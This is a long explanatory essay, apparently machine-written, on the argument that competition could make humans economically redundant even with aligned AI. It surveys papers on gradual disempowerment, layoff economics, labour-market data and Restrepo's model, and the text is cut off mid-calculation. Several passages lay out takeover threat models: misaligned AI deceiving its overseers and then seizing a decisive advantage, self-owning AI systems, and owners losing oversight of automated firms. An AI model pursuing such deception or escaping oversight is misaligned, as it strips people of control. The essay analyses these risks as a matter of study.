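# Human redundancy through economic competition, even with aligned AI

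## What the argument says and where it came from

Human redundancy is a state in which production and decision-making work at least as well without people, so nobody has an economic reason to employ or consult them. Some AI researchers argue that ordinary competition between firms, and between states, could gradually bring this about even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. Economists and other AI researchers dispute almost every step of the argument. Some doubt that machines will ever be good enough to replace people, and others expect people to keep their wages or their control of government even if machines are.

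CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* illustrates the argument with an invented manufacturer, Hammer Co. Its line workers make the hammers, and its office staff handle supplies, sales and accounts. Then a technology company starts selling robots that make hammers much faster, along with AI agents that can run the business side with little oversight. The chief executive has known the workers' families for years and would rather keep the staff. But a competitor buys the robots, and most customers want the cheapest hammer and don't care who made it. So Hammer Co. replaces its line workers with robots and its managers and accountants with AI agents. Only the chief executive is left, and the same economic pressure applies to that job.

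Spread over every firm and every kind of work, the story becomes an argument with five premises:

1. AI systems and robots will be able to do nearly all work, management included, more cheaply than people can.
2. Firms and states that keep people anyway will lose customers, capital, territory or their existence to rivals that do not. (This is what "competitive pressure" means.)
3. Most people's income and influence rest largely on somebody needing their work.
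4. Aligning each AI system with its owner changes none of this, because the pressure falls on the owner.
5. People who have lost their place in this way will find it hard to win back.

Someone can accept the first two and still reject the conclusion, for instance by arguing that voters would tax the robots and live well on the proceeds. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, the blogger jesswhittles lists three assumptions behind the economic part: that AI systems will do most cognitive tasks better than people, that firms will automate most valuable work, and that people will not keep any high-level control over the AI systems in the economy. The blogger finds these debatable but not unreasonable.

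A reader who replied to that post disputed its claim about cognitive tasks. The reader pointed out that nobody could read 10,000 years ago or program 500 years ago, and argued that each new technology has opened up tasks no one had imagined and that people using AI will find more. The historical point is fair, but new tasks help workers only if people are better or cheaper than machines at those too. A machine that learns unfamiliar work as readily as a person does would take over the new tasks as well. The reader also conceded that the speed of the change leaves little time to adapt.

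### Alignment, and why institutions serve people at all

In the narrow sense, an AI system is aligned if it reliably does what its owner or operator wants. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), the fullest statement of the argument so far, uses the word more broadly, for the degree to which any system, from software to a national economy, gives people what they want. It does not claim that today's economies and states do this completely or justly. Hammer Co.'s robots make hammers and its agents cut costs as instructed, so they are aligned in the narrow sense. An economy made up of such firms could still serve people worse than the present one does, and so be less aligned in the broader sense.

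To explain why the present economy serves people, Kulveit and colleagues start from two figures for the United States. Consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70% of GDP, and the labour share, the part of national income that people receive for their work, has stayed at around 60% for over a century on their data. People therefore make most of what the economy produces and also buy most of it. Their example is a cup of coffee, which depends on farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, nearly all of whom are looking after their own interests. They serve the drinker because the drinker has money, which comes mainly from paid work. If AI does the work instead, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, households lose buying power along with wages.

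The two percentages show how closely work and spending are linked today. We can't infer from them what would happen if that link broke, because people can also live on dividends or state transfers, and Kulveit and colleagues allow for both. They are more concerned about influence, which they divide into two kinds.

Explicit influence is deliberate. People vote, strike, boycott a company, buy goods that match their values, or refuse to work in an industry they dislike. Implicit influence is what people have without trying to exercise it. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to educate them and to avoid provoking them too far, and a police officer can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit influence accounts for most of the influence people have, and that people overlook it because no one has ever seen a society without it. The two kinds overlap,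 because a strike is deliberate but has force only while the employer cannot replace the strikers.

History gives this view some support, but states have seized property, revoked rights and carried out genocide while they depended entirely on human labour. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this dependence still left people some influence over such regimes, and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. This protection is slow and unreliable, and they claim that AI could remove even that. They expect the loss to last because redundancy takes away the means by which people have corrected bad governments and employers in the past, such as withholding labour or taxes.

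Comparative advantage is economists' standard reply to the fear that a better producer leaves a worse one with nothing to do. It is the principle that a weaker producer can still gain from trade by doing what it is least bad at. Suppose that in one hour an AI system can draft 20 contracts or answer 40 letters, while a person can draft one contract or answer ten letters. The AI system is better at both, but it gives up half a contract for each letter it answers, while the person gives up only a tenth of a contract. So long as AI hours are scarce, the two together produce more if the person answers the letters.

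The principle implies that the person will still have work, but it doesn't determine the wage. Ten letters would take the AI system fifteen minutes, so no employer has a reason to pay more for the person's hour than fifteen minutes of the AI system's time would cost. That cost depends on the price of compute, the computing capacity available to run AI systems. The person may earn a good living if compute is scarce and expensive, but if it becomes very cheap, the wage can fall below what a person needs to buy food.

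### Three neighbouring worries

In its familiar form, technological unemployment is temporary. Machines took over weaving, washing and arithmetic, and the people who had done that work moved on to other jobs, often more complex ones. Someone still had to know which sum to do on a calculator. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, think AI could differ in kind because it can increasingly both do the sum and judge when it is worth doing, which leaves workers no obvious other work to move to. They are also concerned with more than lost pay. jesswhittles illustrates this with universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, which would provide people without jobs with money but leaves open how they would get power.

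In the redundancy argument, managers, investors and officials each respond to the incentives they face, and their combined choices make humans redundant. No AI system needs to deceive anyone or want anything of its own. This differs from the usual AI takeover scenario, in which misaligned AI systems deceive the people in charge of them for a time and then act abruptly to gain a decisive advantage. Reliable alignment would prevent that kind of takeover.

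Power concentration, in which control over AI and its income passes to a few people, is harder to distinguish from redundancy. If every AI system obeys its owner, what most people lose looks very much like what the owners gain. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a great deal of power might pass to the AI systems themselves, at the expense of people generally. They write that AI labour would run too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee closely, and that some AI systems might even effectively own themselves.

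That last possibility falls outside the assumption of aligned AI, since a system that owns itself has no owner to obey. The argument therefore depends mainly on owners losing oversight. Suppose an owner cannot follow what the firm's AI systems are doing, and would lose to a rival by slowing them down enough to find out. That owner still legally owns the firm and collects the dividends, but has little control over it. Whether this would happen is one of the least certain points in the argument. If owners kept control, the argument would describe most people losing power to a few, which would still be bad but is a different claim from humanity losing power.

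### How the argument developed

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander named an early version of the argument in his 2016 Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* He imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the human race, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and at the end of the supply chain a mother wants to drive her child to soccer practice. The company replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program that runs the business. Each decision makes sense if the goal is profit. Then an algorithm-run fund buys the company, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to similar companies, leaving an economy that keeps growing but no longer serves anyone.

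Alexander then raised the best objection himself. Companies exist because, directly or indirectly, a person wants something, and people would remain the "stockholders of last resort". He could imagine a closed loop, in which a steel company sells only to a maker of mining robots and the robot maker sells only to the steel company, but he thought such loops would form only by accident. Small errors could also add up across a hundred layers of companies that each serve the next. He ended by saying that he did not expect this future, because he thought superintelligent AI would probably transform the world from inside a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it. He saw the long-run danger as an alignment problem, in which companies have no ethics beyond what someone programmed into them. His objection is a bigger problem for the version of the argument with aligned AI than for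 his own, because if every automated firm faithfully serves its shareholders, it is still acting on some person's wishes.

Lists of forerunners usually include *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), which describes a slow catastrophe in which machine learning makes institutions better at getting what they can measure at the expense of what people care about. But in the discussion below the post, Christiano limited its scope to failures of "intent alignment", where researchers have not managed to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Researcher Carl Shulman replied with the complaint that readers were concluding that no robot army ever seizes control. Christiano agreed that in his scenario a takeover would follow, perhaps within about a year.

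Shulman also doubted that the halfway stage could last. He thought that people with fairly well aligned AI would use it to align later systems better and undo the damage, and that people who had lost the power to do that would soon lose nearly everything. Anyone who thinks humans could gradually become redundant in a society with aligned AI has to explain why that society would not use its AI to notice and correct the drift. The usual explanation is competition. Each firm or state may see the problem but be unable to act on it alone without falling behind its competitors.

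The economic argument appears in recognisable form in Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), under the heading "Economic displacement of humans". They imagine idealistic people setting up autonomous corporations to make finance or manufacturing more transparent or efficient. Later, such corporations move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply one another with raw materials. Critch and Krueger consider an economy in which machines do most of the trading and consuming bleak, but not in itself a threat to survival. The threat begins if some group of these corporations can sustain itself and expand entirely without people, because humanity then loses its "trade leverage", meaning that it has nothing left to offer or withhold. The corporations' resource use and waste would by default endanger people, and nobody in particular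 would have been responsible for launching the machine economy as a whole. Critch and Krueger credit Alan Turing with arguing in 1951 that machines could collectively slip beyond human control.

Critch and Krueger said they were not predicting any of this. They added to Alexander's argument a reason why alignment might not be enough. They wrote that the meaning of alignment is fairly clear for one AI system and one person, but much less clear for many systems that serve many people. A breakthrough in the one-to-one case would lead developers to release many such systems at once, into interactions the systems were not designed for.

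*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) took this further with stories of a "production web" of automated companies that trade among themselves. Critch varied which jobs the companies automate first and whether banks and regulators adapt, but gave every story the same ending to suggest that competitive pressure decides the outcome regardless of who fills the roles. Because he wrote the endings, the stories illustrate that claim but cannot test it. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks argued from biology. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise his argument, evolutionary pressures generally favour selfish species, future AIs will probably be among them, and human extinction may follow. They also quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI after human-level systems arrive and dies out as a result. That is one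 person's judgement, and few of the others in this history have given a number.

Kulveit and colleagues drew these strands together in January 2025 and extended them from the economy to culture and the state. They argue that all three have served people tolerably well because they needed people to run, and that they will serve people less well as AI replaces human work and thought in each. Where an institution already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those outcomes more effectively. People also can't count on one institution to rescue another. A government might try to protect workers, for example, but the companies that profit from replacing them can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. In the end, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens. They may live in comfort or be unable to secure food and shelter, but Kulveit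 and colleagues count even the comfortable version as an enormous loss. The argument is conceptual and relies on economic reasoning and historical comparisons, such as with oil states that have little need of their citizens' taxes. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process.

Within the year, the idea had entered the risk literature. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as a separate pathway and classifies it as unintentional and caused by many parties. It presents the pathway as a short chain in which generally capable AI displaces human labour and people lose their autonomy.

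By October 2026 the CBS News article had brought the argument to general news audiences. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks robot capabilities, told the network that gradual disempowerment was his top worry. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, stressed instead that people who stop practising a skill lose it and then cannot step in when a machine fails. Critch and Krueger had listed this as a separate danger, "human enfeeblement", and it calls for a different remedy from gradual disempowerment. Mitchell proposes "strategic friction", keeping people involved at fixed points in the process so that they stay alert and in practice. That may well preserve their skills, but it takes time and money, and Hammer Co.'s competitor can choose not to do it.

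## Why firms replace workers and how far they have gone

Hammer Co. had an easy decision because the robots were plainly cheaper than its workers. Most firms face a harder comparison, because an AI system may do some of a job's tasks well and others badly, someone may have to check its work, and one bad mistake can cost more than a month's wages. So firms tend to decide task by task, and a job disappears when the remaining tasks no longer fill a working day.

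### What one task costs

In an invented example, an insurance clerk earns $30 an hour and processes three claims an hour, so each claim costs $10 in wages. Payroll taxes, benefits and office space add $2 per claim. The clerk gets one claim in 50 wrong, and each mistake costs the insurer $60, which adds an average of $1.20 and brings the full cost of a claim to $13.20.

An AI system uses 50 cents of compute per claim but gets one in ten wrong, and these mistakes add an average of $6 per claim, for a total of $6.50. The insurer can cut this further by paying a clerk $3 to check each claim for five minutes. If the clerk catches four mistakes in five, the total falls to $4.70. A clerk who used to handle three claims an hour now checks twelve, so the insurer needs a quarter as many clerks.

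If a later system gets only one claim in 25 wrong, a claim costs $3.98 with checking and $2.90 without it. There are now too few mistakes to justify the clerk's time, so the remaining clerks lose their jobs too. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites a related result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that giving people an incentive to oversee AI properly becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI gets more reliable.

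Costly mistakes change which option is cheapest. If each mistake cost $600, the cost per claim would be $60.50 for the first AI system without checking, $24 for the clerk alone, and $15.50 for the two together. Even the later system would be cheaper with a checker than without one. We should therefore expect human reviewers to keep their jobs longest where mistakes are expensive and a person can spot them quickly.

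Firms must recruit and train every new clerk, while a second copy of a working AI system costs only the compute it runs on. The first copy can be expensive, though, because an insurer has to connect it to old records, rewrite procedures and test the results. If that costs $200,000 and the system saves $8.50 per claim, an insurer with 100,000 claims a year recovers the money in under three months. An insurer with 2,000 claims a year would need almost twelve years, and will probably wait until somebody sells a ready-made product.

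The law also gives firms a reason to replace workers. Governments levy payroll taxes on wages and regulate hours, minimum pay, notice and dismissal, but generally do none of this for software. Suppose a clerk costs $12 per claim, of which $10 is wages, and an AI system costs $11. Ignoring mistakes, the firm would choose the AI system, although the clerk would be cheaper without the $2 in charges on employment. Rules on dismissal protect people who already have jobs, but a firm can avoid them by not hiring anyone new.

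### Why hiring stops first

A firm that wants fewer clerks can stop replacing those who leave, which requires no severance pay and gives nobody a reason to strike. If 15% leave each year, 100 clerks become 61 in three years.

Training gives firms another reason to cut hiring early. New graduates often cost more than they produce at first. A firm might lose $40,000 on a trainee over two years and then gain $15,000 a year from the trained employee, so it would need almost three more years to break even. If its managers expect AI to take over the job two years after the training ends, they expect to lose $10,000 on the hire, and they will stop taking trainees now, even though no AI system can yet do the work. Even if they are wrong about the AI, the trainees still go without jobs. Students can make the same calculation about whether a degree will pay for itself before AI takes over the work.

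A freeze on junior hiring can lead firms to automate senior jobs too, because senior staff start out as juniors. If firms hire no juniors for ten years, experienced staff become scarce. Their pay rises, and so does the saving from automating their work. A firm could train its own replacements, but rivals that trained nobody could then hire them away. The shortage might still persuade firms to start training again, as shortages have in many trades. Whether firms automate or train depends on how much senior work AI can do by the time the shortage arrives.

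### The AI Layoff Trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider a firm's customers as well as its costs. Most of those customers are themselves employees. They argue that competing firms can automate so much that they reduce their own profits, and that the firms will do so even if they all foresee the loss.

Suppose a job pays 100 and AI can do it for 70, so automating it saves the firm 30. The worker used to spend half of that pay on the industry's products and finds no other income, so the industry loses 50 in sales. If two firms share the market equally, each loses 25 of those sales. The firm that automates comes out 5 ahead and its rival 25 behind, a combined loss of 20.

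| | Firm B keeps its worker | Firm B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps its worker** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −25, B: +5 |
| **Firm A automates** | A: +5, B: −25 | A: −20, B: −20 |

Each firm is 5 better off if it automates, whatever the other does, so automating is what economists call a dominant strategy. Both firms therefore automate and end up 20 worse off than if neither had. More competition strengthens the incentive to automate. With ten firms in the market, each would bear only 5 of the spending lost when it automates, so its gain from automating would rise from 5 to 25, but each would still lose 20 if all ten automated. A firm without rivals would bear the full 50 and keep its worker.

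The full model has *N* identical firms in one industry and a single period. Each firm chooses what fraction of its tasks to automate. Each automated task saves *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI, but each further task is harder to automate than the last, and *k* is the rate at which the difficulty rises. The spending lost per automated task, *ℓ*, is the wage times the share of income that workers spend in the industry times the share of lost pay that no new job or benefit replaces. In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits in the industry.

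Each firm bears only *ℓ/N* of the lost spending, so it automates a fraction (*s* − *ℓ/N*)/*k* of its tasks. The fraction that would maximise the firms' combined profit is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The excess is therefore *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, which grows with the number of firms. (These formulas apply when both fractions lie between 0 and 1.) For illustration, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half of their income in the industry, and 30% of lost pay is replaced. With very many competitors, firms then automate twice as much as would maximise their combined profit.

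The paper also tests whether the excess automation persists without some of these assumptions. If layoffs push wages down, automation saves less and firms do less of it, but each firm still ignores most of the spending its layoffs destroy. The excess disappears only if wages fall almost to the cost of the AI, which hardly helps the workers. New firms can increase the excess by dividing the market further. The excess also grows if AI produces more than a person as well as costing less, because each firm automates more to take customers from its rivals. When all firms do this, the gains cancel out.

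However, cheaper AI can remove the trap for owners. In the two-firm example, if the cost of doing the job with AI falls from 70 to 10, each firm saves 90 and loses 50 when both automate. Both firms gain 40, but the worker is still out of a job. The trap therefore arises when AI is moderately cheap or tasks remain hard to automate. When AI is very cheap, owners would want to replace people even if they could all agree to hold back, which is closer to the prediction in the redundancy argument.

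Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas then rank six policies by whether they remove the excess:

- **A tax on each automated task** removes it, if the tax equals the spending that the firm destroys for its rivals. In the two-firm example that is 25, which turns a private gain of 5 into a loss of 20.
- **Retraining** reduces it, and removes it only if displaced workers recover all of their former pay. If they end up earning more than before, firms automate too little.
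- **Giving workers a share of profits** also reduces it, but if workers spend half of their income in the industry, removing it would take twice the firm's entire profit. No firm would share profits voluntarily, because most of the extra spending would go to its rivals.
- **Bargaining among firms** would work only if every firm joined and kept its word. A pact between some of them reduces the excess, but each member does better by cheating, and the others can't easily see how much it has automated.
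- **A tax on profits** leaves it unchanged. Halving a gain of 5 leaves 2.50, so automating still pays.
- **A universal basic income** leaves it unchanged too, because the payment raises sales by the same amount whether or not a given firm automates.

This ranking uses only one criterion. A basic income can still keep people out of poverty, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say. The automation tax would also be harder to apply in practice than in the model. Officials would have to decide which software does a person's task, and a new firm that never employed a clerk would have no layoffs to count. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records, purchasing records and mandatory reporting. They also warn that if only one country taxed automation, firms might move it abroad. Revenue from the tax could pay for retraining, which would reduce the lost spending and therefore the tax.

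### Where the owners' money goes

Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, argues that the money saved on wages doesn't vanish. He is responding to a widely read scenario by Citrini Research in which AI layoffs cause an economic crisis by 2028. In that scenario, the labour share falls from 56% to 46%. Albrecht points out that the other ten points go to the owners of capital, who spend some of the money and save the rest, which pays for investment such as data centres. Lower prices also leave customers with more to spend.

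Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, whom Albrecht was not answering, consider owners' spending in an extension of their model. They find that it removes the problem only if owners spend at least *ℓ/s* of their profits in the industry. With a loss of 50 and a saving of 30, owners would have to spend 167% of their profits, which is impossible. With a saving of 80, they would have to spend 62.5%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that an economy with many industries would suffer more, because people without wages buy less of everything. That is true, but owners also spend their profits across industries.

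For the economy as a whole, the reply depends on whether somebody invests what the owners save. Albrecht argues from national accounts, in which every dollar of output is a dollar of income to someone. But the accounts also balance in a recession. If owners want to save more than firms want to invest, output and income can fall until saving matches investment.

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models an economy in which workers spend all their wages and rich owners save part of each extra dollar. If the central bank does nothing when automation moves income from workers to owners, spending falls, firms expect weak sales and invest less, and output drops even though productivity has risen. If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, output booms. Investment drives the boom at first, and later workers also consume more, because total output grows by more than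 their share of it shrinks.

The central bank may not be able to achieve full employment. Doing so requires lower real wages at first, and since employers seldom cut pay in money terms, prices have to rise instead. Later, weak spending by workers may require interest rates below zero, which central banks can't easily set. Fornaro and Wolf don't predict a slump, but they recommend employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour, which would also shrink the extra $2 on the insurer's clerk.

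Albrecht's reply therefore holds if owners' savings turn into investment quickly and the central bank has room to act. But it addresses the fear of economic collapse, and workers can become redundant without one. An economy can grow steadily through sales to owners and the building of data centres while workers receive a smaller and smaller share of income.

### What AI can do and what firms do with it

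Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated in 2024 that roughly 80% of US workers have jobs in which language models could affect at least some tasks (cited in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas). *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites a 2025 test in which AI systems matched or beat industry professionals nearly half of the time on a set of economically valuable tasks. AI systems have improved since then. But the researchers who ran the test defined its tasks in advance, whereas a client who pays for a whole project also expects somebody to work out what the job is, chase missing information and deal with complaints. We therefore can't infer from a high score on defined tasks what share of such projects an AI system could finish alone.

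Estimates of AI use depend heavily on whether the survey asks firms or workers. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* reports that 3.7% of US firms said they used AI in the first edition of the Census Bureau's survey on the subject, in September 2023. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys of workers from 2024 and 2025 that put use at close to 50%. These figures come from different years and also count different things. A firm with one occasional user may not report using AI, and a large employer counts as one firm but can account for thousands of workers who use it.

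Company announcements suggest faster change. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas list several, including Salesforce's replacement of 4,000 customer-support staff. In February 2026 Block, a payments company, cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of their roles unnecessary. Such statements are weak evidence about causes, because a chief executive who hired too many people has an incentive to credit AI for the cuts. Investors prefer that explanation to an admission of overhiring.

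Saving money on a task doesn't necessarily reduce the number of jobs. Albrecht gives the example of cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and the number of tellers rose. He also notes that hospitals, builders and government offices change much more slowly than software companies.

### What has happened to young workers

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at any one time. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and compared employment by age.

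They found no general loss of jobs. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed group it rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. That left young workers' employment in the two exposed groups about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

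The details fit the firm's calculation fairly well. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but those already in such jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of how people use Anthropic's AI system Claude, which distinguish handing a task to the AI from working on it together. In occupations where handing over was one standard deviation more common (a typical difference between occupations), employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10% more. Working together was not associated with such a fall, and for people in their forties it was associated with slightly higher employment.

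In NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), Brynjolfsson says that language models learn from written knowledge, which is also most of what a new graduate has to offer. Experienced workers know things that nobody wrote down. If this explanation is right, a freeze on junior hiring could leave employers short of experienced workers later, because people pick up most of this unwritten knowledge in junior jobs.

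The 19% may not hold for the whole country, because ADP's customers in the sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap for young workers between the most and least exposed groups was about 13% in the ADP data but only about 2% in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and chance could explain the 2%. By June 2026 the ADP gap was 18%, but it halved to 9% when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. Something other than AI may be hurting graduates, or AI may be hurting them because it is good at what universities teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap.

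### The rival explanation from remote work

Jobs that AI can help with can often be done from home, so a fall in junior hiring may be due to AI or to remote work, which can leave nobody in the office to train juniors. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tested the two explanations against each other, using 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Exposure to AI predicted a fall in junior hiring when considered alone. Once the analysis included remote work, the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero, while the effect of remote work remained.

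Junior hiring began to fall relative to other hiring in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, as the Harvard economist David Deming notes in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. AI can't have started the decline, because almost no one was using it yet. Joshua Mask of Temple University found lower pay among new workers in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent harm from AI, according to the university's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026).

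Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer both points. When they control for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks only from 18% to 15%. Young workers in exposed jobs also fell behind in occupations that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. On timing, they agree that exposed occupations grew unusually fast early in the pandemic and then fell back. But a correction after a boom should have ended by November 2022, when these occupations had returned to roughly their earlier position, and the decline continued for more than three years after that.

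That makes remote work a plausible cause of the early decline but a less convincing explanation of all that followed. The two teams use different data (payrolls versus online profiles and job advertisements) and define junior workers differently, so neither result refutes the other. Remote work and AI may also both have contributed. Deming suggests that remote work put routine office tasks into machine-readable form, which made them easier to hand to AI later.

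*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also found no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu used the government's monthly household survey. They chose the summer because graduates enter the job market then, and 2026 because it may be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to graduate unemployment but didn't change the result. TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect on hiring* reports averages between 6.3% and 7.8% for earlier summers since 2022.

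Both this result and the payroll study could be right. A graduate who can't find programming work and takes a job in a shop isn't counted in the exposed occupations, but isn't unemployed either. In the ADP data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss. A household survey may also miss a small effect. Still, anyone who claims that AI has already shut graduates out of work has to explain why it doesn't show up in their unemployment rate. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years among young people both with and without degrees, which suggests a weak job market more than a problem specific to office work.

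Another finding seems to contradict the claim that firms are replacing workers with AI. The economist Anders Humlum told NPR about a study of more than 21,000 US firms by Ramp, a financial software company, and Revelio Labs, which analyses workforce data. At the firms that spent most on AI, the number of entry-level employees grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. Growing firms may have more money for both software and staff. Firms that use AI well may also take customers from rivals that don't, and the job losses would then appear at those rivals, which would fit the redundancy argument better. Figures for the adopters alone can't show whether this is happening.

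The evidence so far supports an early and limited version of the process. Some employers have cut junior hiring in the jobs where AI can do the most, and AI is probably part of the reason. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that their trap would show up as falling profits alongside mass layoffs, and that displacement has not reached the necessary scale. Base pay in the ADP data has hardly responded to AI exposure. Employment and base pay do not measure the labour share, which also depends on profits, bonuses and company shares, but they give no sign that firms have stopped needing workers in general.

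It is harder to tell whether the hiring freeze is spreading to more senior workers. Among workers aged 26 to 30, employment was about 4% lower for each standard deviation increase in the handing over of tasks to AI. This difference is less than half that for the youngest group, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. AI could have begun to replace people with a few years' experience, or the difference could reflect people who were not hired at 24, when firms stopped recruiting, and are now 27.

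## What human work earns when machines can do all of it

AI systems can still do only parts of most jobs, but economists have worked out what would happen to pay under full automation, when machines can do every economically valuable task, whether or not it is profitable to use them for all of it. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, concludes that people would earn more on average than they did before machines could do their work, but wages would shrink to almost nothing as a share of national income. The falling share follows from fairly few assumptions, while the higher wages depend on compute and human skill being the only things in short supply.

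### Restrepo's model in a small economy

The contracts and letters used to illustrate comparative advantage can also show how the model works. Suppose an economy of 100 people produces only deals, and each deal needs one contract and two letters. In an hour, a person can draft one contract or answer ten letters. Without AI, a deal takes 72 minutes of work, so the 100 people complete about 83 deals an hour, and each person earns about 0.83 deals an hour.

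An AI system can draft 20 contracts or answer 40 letters an hour. If the economy has 25 such systems, they can draft 500 contracts an hour while people answer the 1,000 letters that go with those contracts.

With 250 AI systems, that division of labour would leave most of them idle, because the people can still answer only 1,000 letters an hour and contracts without letters are useless. So the AI systems start answering letters too. Each takes six minutes to do a whole deal, so on their own they would complete 2,500 deals an hour. Each hour, the people's letters save the AI systems 25 hours of work, which is enough for another 250 deals.

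In a competitive market, people earn what their work adds, which in this example is 2.5 deals an hour each. That is three times their pay without AI, and equals what an AI system could produce in the 15 minutes that an hour of human work saves it. If the number of AI systems then grows to 2,500, output rises from 2,750 deals to 25,250. An hour of human work still saves 15 minutes, so each person still earns 2.5 deals an hour, but people's share of output drops from 9% to 1%.

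Restrepo proves that a much larger class of economies ends up in the same position. For each kind of work, he writes the amount that gets done as

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

where *L* is the human work, *Q* is the compute that goes into the task, and *α* is the compute needed to match one unit of human work. He makes two main assumptions. AI eventually becomes able to do every kind of work at some finite *α*, which is his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the total amount of compute grows without limit. For physical work, *Q* includes energy as well as compute. Work that seems to need a human touch has a high *α*, because Restrepo thinks enough compute could make up for the missing person. He imagines an AI therapist who matches the best in the world, never tires and is always available. Whether patients would accept it is a question about their preferences, and some goods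 may lose their value if no person made them.

He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Output can grow without limit only if the amount of bottleneck work, or the value of one more unit of it, does so too. His examples include food, shelter, energy, logistics, science and policing. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing while both the amount of that work and the value of one more unit stay bounded. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, judicial work and perhaps academic economics. He admits that these are guesses about what people will want in future. Judicial work is a surprising choice, since a larger economy would presumably have more disputes.

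Machines eventually take over every essential task that would otherwise limit growth. If only people could do such a task, the amount of it done would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew. Each additional hour of that work would become more valuable, until it was worth more than the compute needed to replace it.

From then on, an hour of human work is equivalent to a certain amount of compute. If all work is a bottleneck, total output is

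*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is now all the compute in the economy, *H* is the compute that people's work saves, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. People do whatever saves the most compute. In the example they answer letters, which saves 15 minutes an hour, whereas drafting contracts would save three. The plus sign is the important change. Before full automation, more machines made each worker more productive. Now more compute adds to output but leaves the value of a person's work where it was.

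The cap also applies to supplementary work. People may do all of some kinds of it, but only because so many are available that their pay is lower than the cost of replacing them. If a potter's pay rose above that cost, somebody would automate pottery. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, point out that the economy could grow without limit even if machines couldn't do everything. Compute can hardly replace athletes, for example, because spectators pay partly to see human struggle.

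Restrepo concludes that "AGI does not render labor redundant", because a person always saves some compute and so earns a positive wage. This holds in his model because hiring someone costs nothing beyond the wage. If an AI system had to spend 15 minutes briefing the person and checking the letters for every hour of human work, the hour would save no compute, and no employer would want the person even for free. People could therefore become redundant while compute was still scarce. This is most likely where AI systems work much faster than people, because one slow step can hold up all the steps after it.

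### How small labour's share could become

In the model, once machines do all bottleneck work, the labour share can't exceed

human compute / (machine compute + human compute)

where human compute is the amount it would take to replicate everyone's work. As a rough guide, Restrepo uses estimates of the brain's computing power, which range from about 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the high end, 8 billion people amount to 8 × 10²⁷.

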